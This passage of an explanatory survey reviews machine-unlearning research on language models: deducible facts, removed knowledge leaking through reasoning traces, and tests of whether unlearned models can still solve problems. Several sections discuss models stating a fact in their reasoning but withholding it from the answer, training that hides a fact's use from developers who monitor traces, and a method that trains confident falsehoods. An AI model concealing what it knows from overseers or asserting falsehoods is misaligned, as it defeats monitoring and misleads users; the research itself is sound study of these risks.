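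Wei and colleagues also report recall, which is the share of the original supporting triples that the model keeps, so lower is better. This differs from recall in EDU-RELAT, where it is the share of a minimal set that the model loses and higher is better. For Llama after NPO with LoRA and questions, recall was 0.063, meaning the model no longer confidently held 94% of the supporting triples. Yet it gave the same answers as before to 94% of the neighbouring questions. The likely reason for this mismatch is that a triple drops out of the subgraph as soon as the model becomes unsure of it, even if its answer is still Yes.

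### Can the judge be trusted?

The researchers compared the judge with three PhD students on 50 targets, randomly hiding some of the supporting triples so that the cases varied in strength. They report a strong correlation between the judge's average scores and the students'. They also read the judge's written reasoning for all 50 cases and found no use of outside knowledge. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model trained on text that names the designer of Brookfield Place may score a weak argument for that answer too highly, even if its written reasoning never uses outside knowledge. Replacing the names with invented ones would have been a harder test.

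The judge and the human rater disagreed about one subgraph of 47 triples that included the target itself. The judge gave it 5, but the human overlooked the target and gave 0. For the fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina, the judge gave 1 and the human gave 4. The human had reached this true conclusion through three false statements, that Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, that Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and that Pineville is in Iredell County. Pineville is a small town inside Mecklenburg County.

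The path passed because both raters must treat the model's Yes answers as facts. A model that answers Yes too readily when asked about plausible pairs of places will produce many supporting triples, some of them wrong, and the target will look well supported. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extracted knowledge may be inaccurate. They also note that their search may miss relevant facts and that a real adversary may reason better than either kind of judge, which would make the test too lenient. It is hard to say which error is larger.

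### Larger models

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter books. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths.

The new effectiveness score is defined differently from the earlier one, so the numbers are not comparable. No judge scores the result after unlearning. A path's strength is the model's confidence in the fact on it that the model is least sure of, and the score is the average proportion by which the paths have weakened. If the model gets any fact on a path wrong, the path counts as fully broken. The target fact is not part of any path, so the score measures only the supporting facts.

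When Wang and colleagues unlearned only the targets, by training all the weights, the score was between 0.56 and 0.84 on Qwen and between 0.11 and 0.57 on Gemma, depending on the method. They call this an illusion of forgetting, but the Qwen figures could as easily suggest the reverse, since removing the target alone had broken most of the paths. Some of that is probably general damage, because the same models changed about 5% to 15% of their answers about neighbouring facts, and a path of two or three facts fails if any one of them does.

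An average over paths overstates how well unlearning works, because a person needs only one path to recover the fact. The books gave about 32 verified paths per target on Qwen, so if four-fifths of them break, about six remain. With LoRA on the same model, the scores ranged from −0.64 to 0.11, so several methods left the supporting facts stronger than before. Wang and colleagues also removed selected supporting facts together with the target, which raised the score for every method they tried.

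### Is a deducible fact a failure of unlearning?

These tests all show that a reasoner with access to the model could reconstruct the fact, but not that the model does so itself. For EDU-RELAT, a computer program applies the 48 rules, and in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, o4-mini draws the inference. Nobody asked the unlearned model to combine the facts. The set-up even provides some evidence that the model doesn't deduce the fact, because a target counts as directly forgotten only when the model fails to give it. If the model still held the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father but could not say who Camila's child was, it had not made the deduction, at least for that question. Language models often fail to draw a conclusion even when they hold the premises, as GPT-J's failures on MQuAKE's chains show.

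If models regularly rebuilt removed facts from neighbouring ones, one might expect well-connected facts to leak most. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how entangled facts about Harry Potter and American senators were with the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, the models recalled more entangled facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the correlation became negative, so the models recalled more entangled facts less often than less entangled ones. A fact can be entangled without being deducible, and this result covers only one of the study's two unlearning methods. Still, it doesn't support the idea that models use neighbouring facts to recover a removed fact when asked for it directly.

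The search for supporting facts follows paths that end at the removed object, so the tester has to know the answer in advance, an advantage that an attacker may lack. An attacker trying to find out what B+H Architects created would have to follow every path from the firm, including those that lead to the wrong buildings, and then choose among them. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the subgraphs support false candidates. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model and may count it as knowledge that survived. The tester's yes-or-no questions supply the names, so the model only has to agree, although asking them doesn't retrain the model.

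A more serious objection is that deep unlearning conflicts with the usual definition of unlearning, in which the ideal is a model retrained without the removed statement. A model retrained without the statement about Camila's child would still hold the facts about the husband and the father, so it would fail the test of deep unlearning. A method that passed would have to make the model forget facts that the retrained model remembers, which the usual definition counts as an error.

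*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) requires that deletion have essentially the same effect as if the company had never received the data. Its definition assumes that the person asks for everything they sent to be deleted and doesn't share any of it with others, so that none of it remains in other stored information. Without some such assumption, the company may be unable to track which information depends on the deleted data. The definition is clear because it excludes many of the cases in which deleted data could be deduced from what remains.

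The reply starts from what a person wants when they ask for deletion. If Camila asks a company to make its model forget who her child is, she presumably wants to keep strangers from learning it from the model. It helps her little that the model no longer states the fact if a stranger can ask it who her husband is and then whose father he is. It makes no difference to her whether the model or the stranger combines the two answers. The argument is at least as strong for dangerous knowledge, where the person asking may be quite capable of combining the parts.

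Database researchers have debated the same problem in much simpler systems. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, give the example of an employee whose salary band is deleted from a company's records, while her team, job title, level and manager remain. Because pay at her level varies little, anyone who sees the record can infer the salary band. They argue that deletion should limit what can be inferred from the remaining data, and that database systems fall short of what users and regulators expect from deletion and what applications require.

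They would let some related data stay, because an observer could have inferred something about the salary band from other data even if the company had never stored it. They call what could be inferred without the stored value the pre-insertion level, and suggest it as a natural target. Deletion would then need to remove only what storing the value added to what people could infer. They would also measure how much the system changes an adversary's beliefs, rather than how strong those beliefs are. The judge's score from 0 to 5 has no such baseline. Anyone with a map can see which county Bridgewater Township is in, so a model that helps someone infer it has revealed almost nothing.

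The pre-insertion level is close to the retrained reference. This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because much depends on what the deletion request covers. If the model learned all three facts about Camila's family from one document, and the request is to delete that document, a retrained model would lose all three and could no longer deduce the target. An unlearned model that kept the two supporting facts, her husband and his father, would fail by either standard. If the supporting facts came from elsewhere, such as a public page about Wyatt's father, the retrained model would keep them. Removing them would then go beyond deletion to deciding what the model may reveal, and would take away a fact about Wyatt and his father at Camila's request. Experiments that remove a single triple don't distinguish these cases, because a triple doesn't include its source.

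Removing supporting facts can also reveal information about the fact being protected. In the salary example, suppose that team and job title predict pay only for the higher bands. If the system deletes the employee's team and title to hide her salary, an observer who knows how the system works can conclude that she is probably in one of those bands. Chakraborty and colleagues found no existing system that controls this kind of leak. If a language model answers questions about everyone in a family except Camila's husband, an observer might draw a similar inference, though nobody seems to have tested this.

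Because EDU-RELAT's families are invented, researchers could ask an unlearned model and a retrained one about Camila's child, both directly and with an instruction to reason step by step. The published experiments don't make this comparison. If the unlearned model produced "Wyatt" more often, both sides of the dispute would call that a failure. If both models produced it equally often, whether that was acceptable would depend on why the removal was requested.

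## Removed facts in the written reasoning of reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a reasoning trace before giving a final answer. The trace can contain a removed fact even when the answer doesn't, and a test that checks only the answer would count the fact as forgotten.

### Stated, withheld or left unwritten

Suppose a reasoning model was made to unlearn that Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive, and a user asks where Tesla's chief executive was born. The model might write "Tesla's chief executive is Elon Musk, and he was born in Pretoria" in its reasoning, then answer "Pretoria". A test that searches only the answer for Musk's name would miss that the model had used the removed fact.

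The model might also state the fact in its trace but withhold it from its answer. For example, it might write "Tesla's chief executive is Elon Musk, but I have no information about this person" and then answer "I don't know". Even a test that checks the answer for "Pretoria", Musk's birthplace, would count this as forgetting.

The answer may also be right even though the trace never states the fact. For example, the model writes "The head of Tesla comes from South Africa, I think from Pretoria" and answers "Pretoria". It may have used the link to Musk without writing his name, or it may have taken a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the trace. This case is probably common, since the model in *ShadowBench* often answered correctly even when told not to write the person's name.

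### Hazardous knowledge left in traces

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU, which pushes internal representations towards a random vector, to two reasoning models. DeepSeek had trained both, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, on the reasoning of its larger model R1. RMU cut the Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Judged by its answers, the model had lost most of the hazardous knowledge.

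The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the traces. It received the question, the right option and the model's text, and chose one of four grades:

1. The text is irrelevant, repetitive or uninformative.
2. It adds knowledge relevant to the question.
3. It correctly rules out a wrong option.
4. It indicates, supports or analyses the right option.

Grades 2 to 4 counted as leaks. RMU removed much of the leakage from the traces too, but a substantial part remained. The share of traces that leaked fell from 72.5% to 19.7% for the Llama model and from 86.5% to 31.2% for the Qwen model.

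These percentages are an imprecise measure of surviving hazardous knowledge. Harmless textbook knowledge is enough for grade 2, and a model guessing at random would pick the right option a quarter of the time and could then earn grade 4. But in both examples Wang and colleagues print, the model after RMU argues for the right option in its trace and then picks a wrong one. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore came from answers that didn't match the model's reasoning.

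Two simple remedies hardly helped, and neither lowered the leak rate by more than four points on either model. One forced the model to begin with an empty reasoning block, but the model often carried on reasoning after it. The other penalised words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce second thoughts.

Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU to the traces:

1. Divide each hazardous text into segments of equal length.
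2. Put the marker that opens a reasoning block before each segment, and have the model write a trace.
3. Change the weights so that the representations of these traces at one layer move towards a random vector.
4. At the same time, keep the representations of worked mathematics solutions close to what they were.

In symbols, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert M_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert M_\theta(m)-M_0(m)\rVert^2\right],$$

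where $r_i$ is the trace for segment $i$, $m$ is a mathematics trace, $M_\theta$ and $M_0$ give the representations in the changed and original models, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ sets its length. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the two added terms count.

R²MU cut the leak rate to 1.0% on the Llama model and zero on the Qwen model, while answer accuracy stayed at about 31%. The Llama model averaged 52.6% on three mathematics and science tests, almost the same as before unlearning. When R²MU was used without its term for mathematics traces, the model scored zero on all three. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.0% to 46.4%, about as much as with RMU.

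In the printed traces, the model responds to hazardous questions after R²MU with broken phrases that repeat "wait" and "no" endlessly. These traces get grade 1, as does a sensible trace from a model that doesn't know the answer, so the low leak rate doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A developer who only wants to keep hazardous text away from users may still accept gibberish.

### Invented authors who come with reasoning

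Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) ran the same kind of test for personal facts in *R-TOFU*. They added a reasoning trace to every question about TOFU's invented authors. To make the traces realistic, they had GPT-4o rewrite each question to be about a real author and collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the rewritten questions. GPT-4o then wrote traces for the invented authors in the same style. Finally, they trained the Llama-based DeepSeek model on all the questions, traces and answers.

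They tried gradient ascent on the answer, the trace or both. They also trained the model to say "I don't know" in the answer only, in both the answer and the trace, or after a coherent trace that grows more uncertain. The table shows how much each version forgot, from 0 (least) to 1 (most).

| Training | Two authors, answers | Two authors, traces | Twenty authors, answers | Twenty authors, traces |
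|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on answers | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Gradient ascent on traces | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent on both | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "I don't know" as the answer | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" in both places | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain trace, then "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about two authors gave by far the best answer score and the worst trace score. This result was likely, since the training examples kept the original traces, facts included, and followed them with "I don't know". Only the answer counted towards the loss, so the model in effect learned to state a fact in its trace and then withhold it from its answer.

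When the model was made to unlearn facts about two authors, gradient ascent on the reasoning traces removed more of the answers than gradient ascent on the answers themselves. Yoon and colleagues say this is because disrupting the trace blocks the steps the model needs to reach the answer. But the traces also repeat the facts, so training on them may have targeted each fact more often. With twenty authors, gradient ascent on the answers removed more, so the two-author result is weak evidence that the model depends on its written reasoning.

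The model was also damaged. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, tested the version released with R-TOFU and found that it solved none of the problems in a standard school mathematics test, though the DeepSeek model it came from had solved 62%. They trained a less damaged version and repeated the experiment on two authors. Training "I don't know" as the answer again gave a large gap, 0.93 for answers and 0.25 for traces, so the main finding doesn't depend on the damaged model.

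### What the model should write instead

Gradient ascent and R²MU stop the model from writing something but don't specify what it should write instead. Three methods from 2026 specify the replacement in different ways.

CiPO replaces the fact with a false one. The model generates a wrong answer and a trace that leads to it. Further training makes this version more likely than the model's current output, which is regenerated each round to catch new leaks. Li and colleagues tested the method on roughly 130 questions about real public figures. The model's accuracy fell from 80% to 32%, while its accuracy on questions about facts it was meant to keep rose slightly, from 79% to 81%. The average leak score of the traces fell from 0.79 to 0.44, so more than half of the leakage remained. The model also learns to assert falsehoods. In one training example, the trace "confirms" that an author with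 the wrong name was born on the date in the question. Li and colleagues argue that consistent refusals would reveal which facts the developer had removed, but a confident falsehood about a real person could do more harm than a refusal.

*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead teaches the model to end its reasoning naturally without disclosing the fact. When the model's traces leak the fact, another language model rewrites them to end in a refusal. The researchers find a short sequence of vectors that produces this behaviour when added after the prompt, then train the weights to produce it without the vectors. When the Llama model was made to forget two authors, GUARD scored 0.83 for forgetting in answers and 0.63 in traces, against 0.96 and 0.94 for R²MU. But GUARD scored 0.92 for well-formed text without invented facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, while R²MU scored 0.02.

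*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the reasoning trace sentence by sentence, and at the first leak the system discards the rest, inserts a learned sequence of vectors and lets the model continue from there. On the Llama model, no final answer leaked with two, ten or twenty authors removed, and the model refused every direct question coherently. No answers leaked on new questions that each drew on about three of the removed facts, either. But these questions still asked for removed information, so they don't show whether the model could use a removed fact to reach some other answer. *STaR* (Zhou, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes during generation, by blocking words and phrases linked to the forget set.

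R²MU's results vary so much between these papers that it is hard to use as a baseline. After removing two authors from the model, Li and colleagues measured scores of only 0.49 for answers and 0.46 for traces. Maccoby and Wang measured complete forgetting, but 95% of the responses were incoherent. Differences in the strength of the training probably explain much of this variation.

Both GUARD and REDaCT treat invented details as a failure, although a reference model retrained without the removed facts might well invent some too. A refusal is safer and more honest, but it may not match what the retrained model would do.

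### How a judge scores a trace from 0 to 1

R-TOFU, CiPO and REDaCT use nearly the same instructions for the judge. A language model receives the question, the forgotten answer and the trace, and rates how far the trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the answer. A score of 0 means the trace shows no sign of the answer, and 1 means the answer is clearly present. The instructions give no examples of what deserves 0.3 or 0.7, so the score for a hint depends on the judge. A model that states the fact in four traces out of ten can also get the same average as one that hints at it in all of them.

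Lucky guesses in a reasoning trace can be hard to tell from remembered facts. In an example trace from Li and colleagues, the model tries to recall when Daniel Defoe was born, considering the 1620s, 1660 and 1670 before settling on 1660, the reference answer. If an unlearned model wrote this, a judge given the right answer would probably score it highly. But a model that knew only roughly when Defoe lived might also propose 1660, because it is a round number. Repeating the question many times would help, because a model that remembers the year should favour it over other plausible years more strongly than a retrained model does.

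Whether a lucky guess is a leak depends on the purpose of the test. A trace that lists three dates reveals less than a plain statement would, because the reader doesn't know which date is right. Maccoby and Wang tell the judge that grades final answers to count a right answer as a leak even if the model adds "maybe" or "I think". In GUARD, the judge that helps choose between training checkpoints must count a doubtful case as a leak. These rules suit a developer who would rather raise false alarms than miss a disclosure, but they overstate how much the model remembers.

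An author's name can also mislead the judge when the question already contains it, because repeating the name reveals nothing. Yan and colleagues, and Maccoby and Wang, say this in some of their judges' instructions, but the shared instructions for scoring traces from 0 to 1 don't mention it.

R-TOFU tries to make the score more reliable by combining the judge with two measures of similarity. It compares each sentence or step of the original trace with the most similar one in the new trace, so that a change of order doesn't look like forgetting. If $R$ is the average overlap in wording, $C$ the average similarity in meaning and $J$ the judge's score, the forgetting score for traces is their harmonic mean after subtracting each from 1:

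$$\mathrm{CFE} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-R}+\dfrac{1}{1-C}+\dfrac{1}{1-J}}.$$

This combination gives gibberish a high score because output such as a row of full stops doesn't resemble the original trace. A coherent refusal often begins by repeating the question, as the original trace did, so it looks similar even if it discloses nothing. Maccoby and Wang found that, with twenty authors removed, R²MU's output was less similar to the original trace by both measures than their own system's refusals were for 385 of 400 questions. Putting their average scores into the formula gives about 0.93 for R²MU and 0.71 for the refusals. GUARD's trace scores, between 0.60 and 0.70, may therefore be close to the highest a coherent trace can get, and they don't mean that a third of the facts leaked.

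For this reason Maccoby and Wang score traces with the judge alone, and separately count refusals, inventions and incoherent responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o both judged 100 traces, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 and differed by 0.08 on average. The sample ranged from traces full of facts to gibberish, which makes agreement easier. Both judges also followed the same instructions, so they could agree while making the same mistake about a lucky guess.

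### Removing the fact or only the sentence

A low leak score means that the model didn't write the fact. If training on traces only teaches the model not to write "Elon Musk", it may still use the fact without writing it. Unlearning would then have hidden this use from developers who monitor traces, leaving them worse off than before.

REDaCT leaves the fact in the weights. Maccoby and Wang call their system a mitigation rather than a deletion, and anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the classifier. The methods that change the weights could in principle remove the fact, so they need further tests to show whether they do.

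Yoon and colleagues ran one such test by making their unlearned models skip the trace or replace it with a short remark that no thinking was needed. After four rounds of training to say "I don't know" in both the trace and the answer, the model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally. When it skipped the reasoning, its answers again overlapped strongly with the removed ones. This suggests that the training had tied the refusal to the usual form of a response and left at least some of the facts in place. However, the DeepSeek model scored 0.40 on ROUGE for these questions before it learned anything about the authors, so only a score above that level is evidence of memory.

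Skipping the trace can also fail to reveal a fact that the model still holds, for instance if training taught it to refuse both with and without a trace. GUARD kept most of its effect when Yan and colleagues reworded the questions, used role-play or pressed the model over three turns. With ten authors removed, the answer score fell from 0.84 to 0.78 at worst. This shows that the refusal doesn't depend on the exact wording of the training questions, but not that the facts are gone, because a thoroughly learned refusal would hold up either way.

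A stronger test would supply the start of the model's reasoning trace, stopping just before the removed name, and compare the probability of that name with those of similar names. For a model trained with CiPO, the tester could ignore the false answer the model was trained to give and check whether the true answer is still more likely than other wrong answers. The model's internal representations could also reveal a fact that it never writes.

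The most direct evidence would come from questions that require the removed fact but have a different answer. Researchers could write such questions about the fictional authors in R-TOFU and give them to an unlearned model and to one retrained without the facts, with and without a reasoning trace. If the unlearned model answered more of them correctly than the retrained one, it would still be using the facts, even if they didn't appear in its traces. Equal scores would suggest that the facts had been removed, provided the unlearned model still did well on the authors it was meant to keep.

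## Problem solving that depends on removed knowledge

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn Thales's theorem, the fact that a triangle drawn in a circle with a diameter as one side has a right angle opposite that side. A student then asks the model for the length of BC in a circle through the points A, B and C, where AB is a diameter of length 10 and AC has length 6.

The answer is 8, and the model could find it in several ways. It could use Thales's theorem without naming it, by treating the angle at C as a right angle and applying Pythagoras's theorem. It could rederive Thales's theorem by proving that the angle is right. Or it could avoid the theorem by putting A at (−5, 0) and B at (5, 0). C's distances from A and the centre then place it at (−1.4, 4.8), which is 8 from B. The model might also guess, because 6, 8 and 10 are the sides of a familiar triangle, so a careful tester would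 choose less convenient numbers.

When a model correctly solves a problem that is normally solved with a theorem it was made to unlearn, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the theorem or found another method. Unlearning failed only if the model remembered it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model forgot the theorem either, because unlearning may have damaged some other ability that the problem requires.

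### Early downstream tests were quizzes

A downstream test measures how well a model does a separate task, rather than whether it reproduces the material it was meant to forget. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found only one such test in 17 earlier works on unlearning. They ran their own on a version of Llama-2 7B whose makers had trained it to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearned model had scored 77% lower than the original on its makers' measure of how much Harry Potter content appeared when it continued a passage.

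Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the books. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original when writing short answers, and only slightly worse when choosing between two options. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the training had mainly taught the model to avoid words from the books, which it doesn't need when answering "A" or "B".

Trivia questions still test recall of the facts, so this changed the format but did not test problem solving. Format alone can change how successful unlearning appears. Feng and colleagues reached drastically different conclusions about the same unlearned models when they used different tasks, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that models with equal multiple-choice scores can differ significantly in their open-ended answers. For hazardous subjects, researchers still commonly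 rely on multiple-choice accuracy, which is weak evidence about whether an unlearned model could help someone with a practical project.

### Applied tasks in code and science

Programming comes closest to an applied test, because researchers can use real code that people left unfinished. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to make three code models unlearn outdated functions in popular Python libraries. They collected pieces of unfinished code and had each model complete every piece five times. They kept the pieces for which at least one completion used the outdated function, then used half of these for unlearning and most of the rest for testing.

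One piece of code has to check whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of the five completions, one used the outdated function `torch.norm`, one used its recommended replacement, and three compared the positions in other ways. So Liu and colleagues don't require the replacement, and they separately measure whether the model still produces the other solutions it used before.

Gradient ascent and two other methods cut the average share of completions that used the outdated function to below 6%, both in the code used for unlearning and in new code. These three methods also did the most damage to the models' other coding abilities. Of the eight methods, gradient ascent with retain training best balanced removing the outdated function with preserving those abilities.

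Forgetting carried over well to new situations here, unlike in most tests with multi-hop questions. But the original models may have used the outdated function fairly rarely, since code qualified if just one completion in five used it. The test also measures habit more than knowledge, because a model that never writes `torch.norm` may retain the knowledge of what it computes. A better test of indirect use would be to have the model find a bug in an old program that contains `torch.norm`.

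Other researchers have removed the whole skill of programming. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), the unlearned model could still do school mathematics but solved none of the problems in a standard programming test, which checks each program by running it. A model that can't program will fail every coding task whatever facts it holds, so this result doesn't show whether models can still use individual facts they were made to unlearn. A model can also score zero because unlearning damaged it more broadly. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), a method that deletes neurons was supposed to remove coding and keep mathematics, but the model wrote nonsense even when the method deleted only 0.01% of its neurons.

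The evidence for science is thinner. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, took claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim, used some to unlearn it and held out the rest for testing. On computer science claims, gradient ascent with retain training cut the share of questions that OLMo, an open model, answered exactly from 94.2% to 58.2% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the held-out questions.

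Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress answers to particular questions rather than the claim behind them, but some of their results are less clear. On medical claims, NPO with retain training cut Llama's rate of exact answers from 71.9% to 26.7% on the set used for unlearning and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other set. The model improved on retained questions from the same papers, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 64.8% to 47.3%.

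All these questions were multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank, or about whether one statement explains another. No published study seems to have asked an unlearned model to plan an experiment or weigh evidence when the right decision depends on a removed claim.

### Removing a result and everything that leads to it

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using unlearning to test whether language models can make discoveries. Ablation means removing part of a system to see how the rest works without it. When a model proves a theorem, it may be reproducing a proof from its training data. Yang would remove the theorem from the model, along with everything that leads to it, and test whether the model can derive it again.

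The material to remove is the forget-closure of the result. It has five parts, which the table illustrates with Thales's theorem.

| Part of the forget-closure | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct statements and proofs | "The angle in a semicircle is a right angle" |
| Paraphrases | "A diameter makes an angle of 90° at any other point on the circle" |
| Lemmas (smaller results) that entail it | An angle at the edge of a circle is half the angle at the centre on the same arc |
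| Chains of facts that lead to it | A side $c$ opposite an angle $C$ has length $2R\sin C$, where $R$ is the circle's radius; a diameter has length $2R$; so $\sin C = 1$ |
| Other formulations with the same result | If AB is a diameter, then $AC^2 + BC^2 = AB^2$ |

After removing all this, the tester gives the model a set of axioms and tools and asks for a proof, which a program such as Lean can check. Suppose the model may use two simple facts, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° and that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. A line from the centre O to C divides the triangle into two smaller ones. Because OA, OB and OC are all radii, the angle at A equals one part of the angle at C, and the angle at B equals the other part. If these angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the whole triangle gives

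$$\alpha + \beta + (\alpha + \beta) = 180^\circ, \qquad \text{so}\quad \alpha + \beta = 90^\circ,$$

which is the angle at C.

The example also shows why it is hard to decide which facts belong in a forget-closure. The two simple facts together entail the theorem, so on a literal reading they belong in the closure, but so do the axioms of geometry, which entail every theorem. The tester has to leave some of these facts in the model, and a model that keeps the two simple facts has a much easier task than one that must first prove them. A minimal deep unlearning set blocks every deduction of the target, whereas Yang's test has to leave at least one deduction possible, or the model could never succeed.

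Before the test, Yang would check for leaks with paraphrases and multi-hop questions, look for traces of the result in the model's internal representations, and see whether a little further training brings the result back. Otherwise, a successful proof might still come from memory. Yang reports no experiments but suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast way to find a word in a text.

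### Reinventing twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this proposal with KMP and 19 other well-known algorithms. They made three open models unlearn one algorithm at a time. During training, another language model rewarded each response only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm.

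They then gave the unlearned models programming problems with time limits that ruled out the usual slower solutions. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm. In each attempt, it could run and revise its code for up to 20 rounds, and the same unlearned model commented on programs that failed. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. "Nothing revealed" is the percentage of responses to questions about the algorithm in which a judge found no knowledge of it. The other columns give the percentage of attempts that solved the programming problem.

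| Algorithm and purpose | Nothing revealed | Solved before unlearning | Solved after | Solved after, with step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Union-find (which items are connected) | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Dijkstra (shortest route) | 72.1 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 85.9 |
| Euclid (greatest common divisor) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.5 | 86.7 |
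| Prim (cheapest connecting network) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| KMP (finding a word in a text) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Pollard's rho (factoring a number) | 100.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 96.0 | 80.7 | 30.1 | 72.5 |

When asked about Kadane's algorithm and union-find, the model revealed almost nothing, but it solved nearly as many problems as before. Testing it only with questions would have badly underestimated what it could do. The experiment can't show whether the model remembered these algorithms or reinvented them. Kadane's algorithm is only a few lines long, and Zhao and colleagues removed knowledge of the algorithm itself without trying to remove a full forget-closure.

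For nine of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models solved any problem without hints after unlearning, although at least one model had done so for each algorithm before. So unlearning often stops models from using knowledge as well as from recalling it. The results with hints suggest that the models could still program. Feedback on failed programs helped the models succeed more often but not with more algorithms. Even when a larger model that had unlearned nothing gave the feedback, Qwen's average rose only to 36.6%.

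The missing algorithms may still have been in the weights after unlearning. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the original models unchanged and only stopped them from writing the names of algorithms. Qwen's average fell from 80.7% to 57.9%, and its score on Pollard's rho fell from 75% to zero. The 22.8-point drop in the average was almost half as large as the drop that unlearning caused. On Google's Gemma-4 12B, blocking names caused about 70% as large a drop as unlearning did.

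Blocking the names also made the models worse at reasoning in general, because the blocked tokens occur in other words. Qwen's score on a mathematics competition fell from 81.3% to 72.4%. This decline probably explains only some of the failures on the algorithms. A model seems to use a name to retrieve a method, much as the model in *ShadowBench* used Elon Musk's name to get from one fact about him to another.

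The training may also have discouraged the models from reinventing the algorithms. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward if a response correctly described the central idea, even if the model had derived it afresh. Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as roughly an upper limit on what a model could invent by itself, but the rate could underestimate this ability if the model had learned to avoid an idea it might otherwise have found. They kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to reduce this risk. The models also still wrote the algorithm when hints described it, although following a description is easier than coming up with the idea.

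Some programs pass the tests without using the removed algorithm. One problem asks for the item that makes up more than half of a list, and Gemma wrote a program that checks 64 semi-random positions. It passed every test, although it would fail on some lists. Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program and didn't count this one.

Each combination of model and algorithm was tested with only one unlearned model, so the result for any single combination may be unreliable. For example, Gemma solved 52.3% of the Dijkstra problems before unlearning and 88.3% afterwards, an increase we wouldn't expect if unlearning had simply removed knowledge.

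### Removing one step of reasoning

All these tests depend on the researchers knowing which knowledge a task requires. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check this in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They wanted to know whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that leads it to its answer. Deleting a step from the text can't show this, because the model may fill in the missing information from its weights, so they tried to remove the step from the weights.

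The model first answers a multiple-choice question with written reasoning, which the researchers split into sentences. They make a separate copy of the model unlearn each sentence, using NPO with a term that keeps other predictions stable. They train only on content words such as nouns and verbs, so that the model doesn't forget how to write an explanation. Each copy then answers the original question without written reasoning. If $M$ is the original model, $M_i$ the copy that has unlearned step $i$, and $y$ the original answer, the importance of the step is

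$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M_i).$$

Across four models and four sets of questions, removing at least one step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, it changed more answers than having another model insert a mistake into the written reasoning.

Some answers would change anyway, because any training disturbs a model a little. Tutek and colleagues measured this on 20 other questions from the same set. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, about 1.7% of those answers changed after each step they removed. With roughly five steps per question, about 8% of the original answers might change by accident, but 39.6% actually changed. For Mistral on sports questions, the same estimate is 23%, about half of the 45.3% observed.

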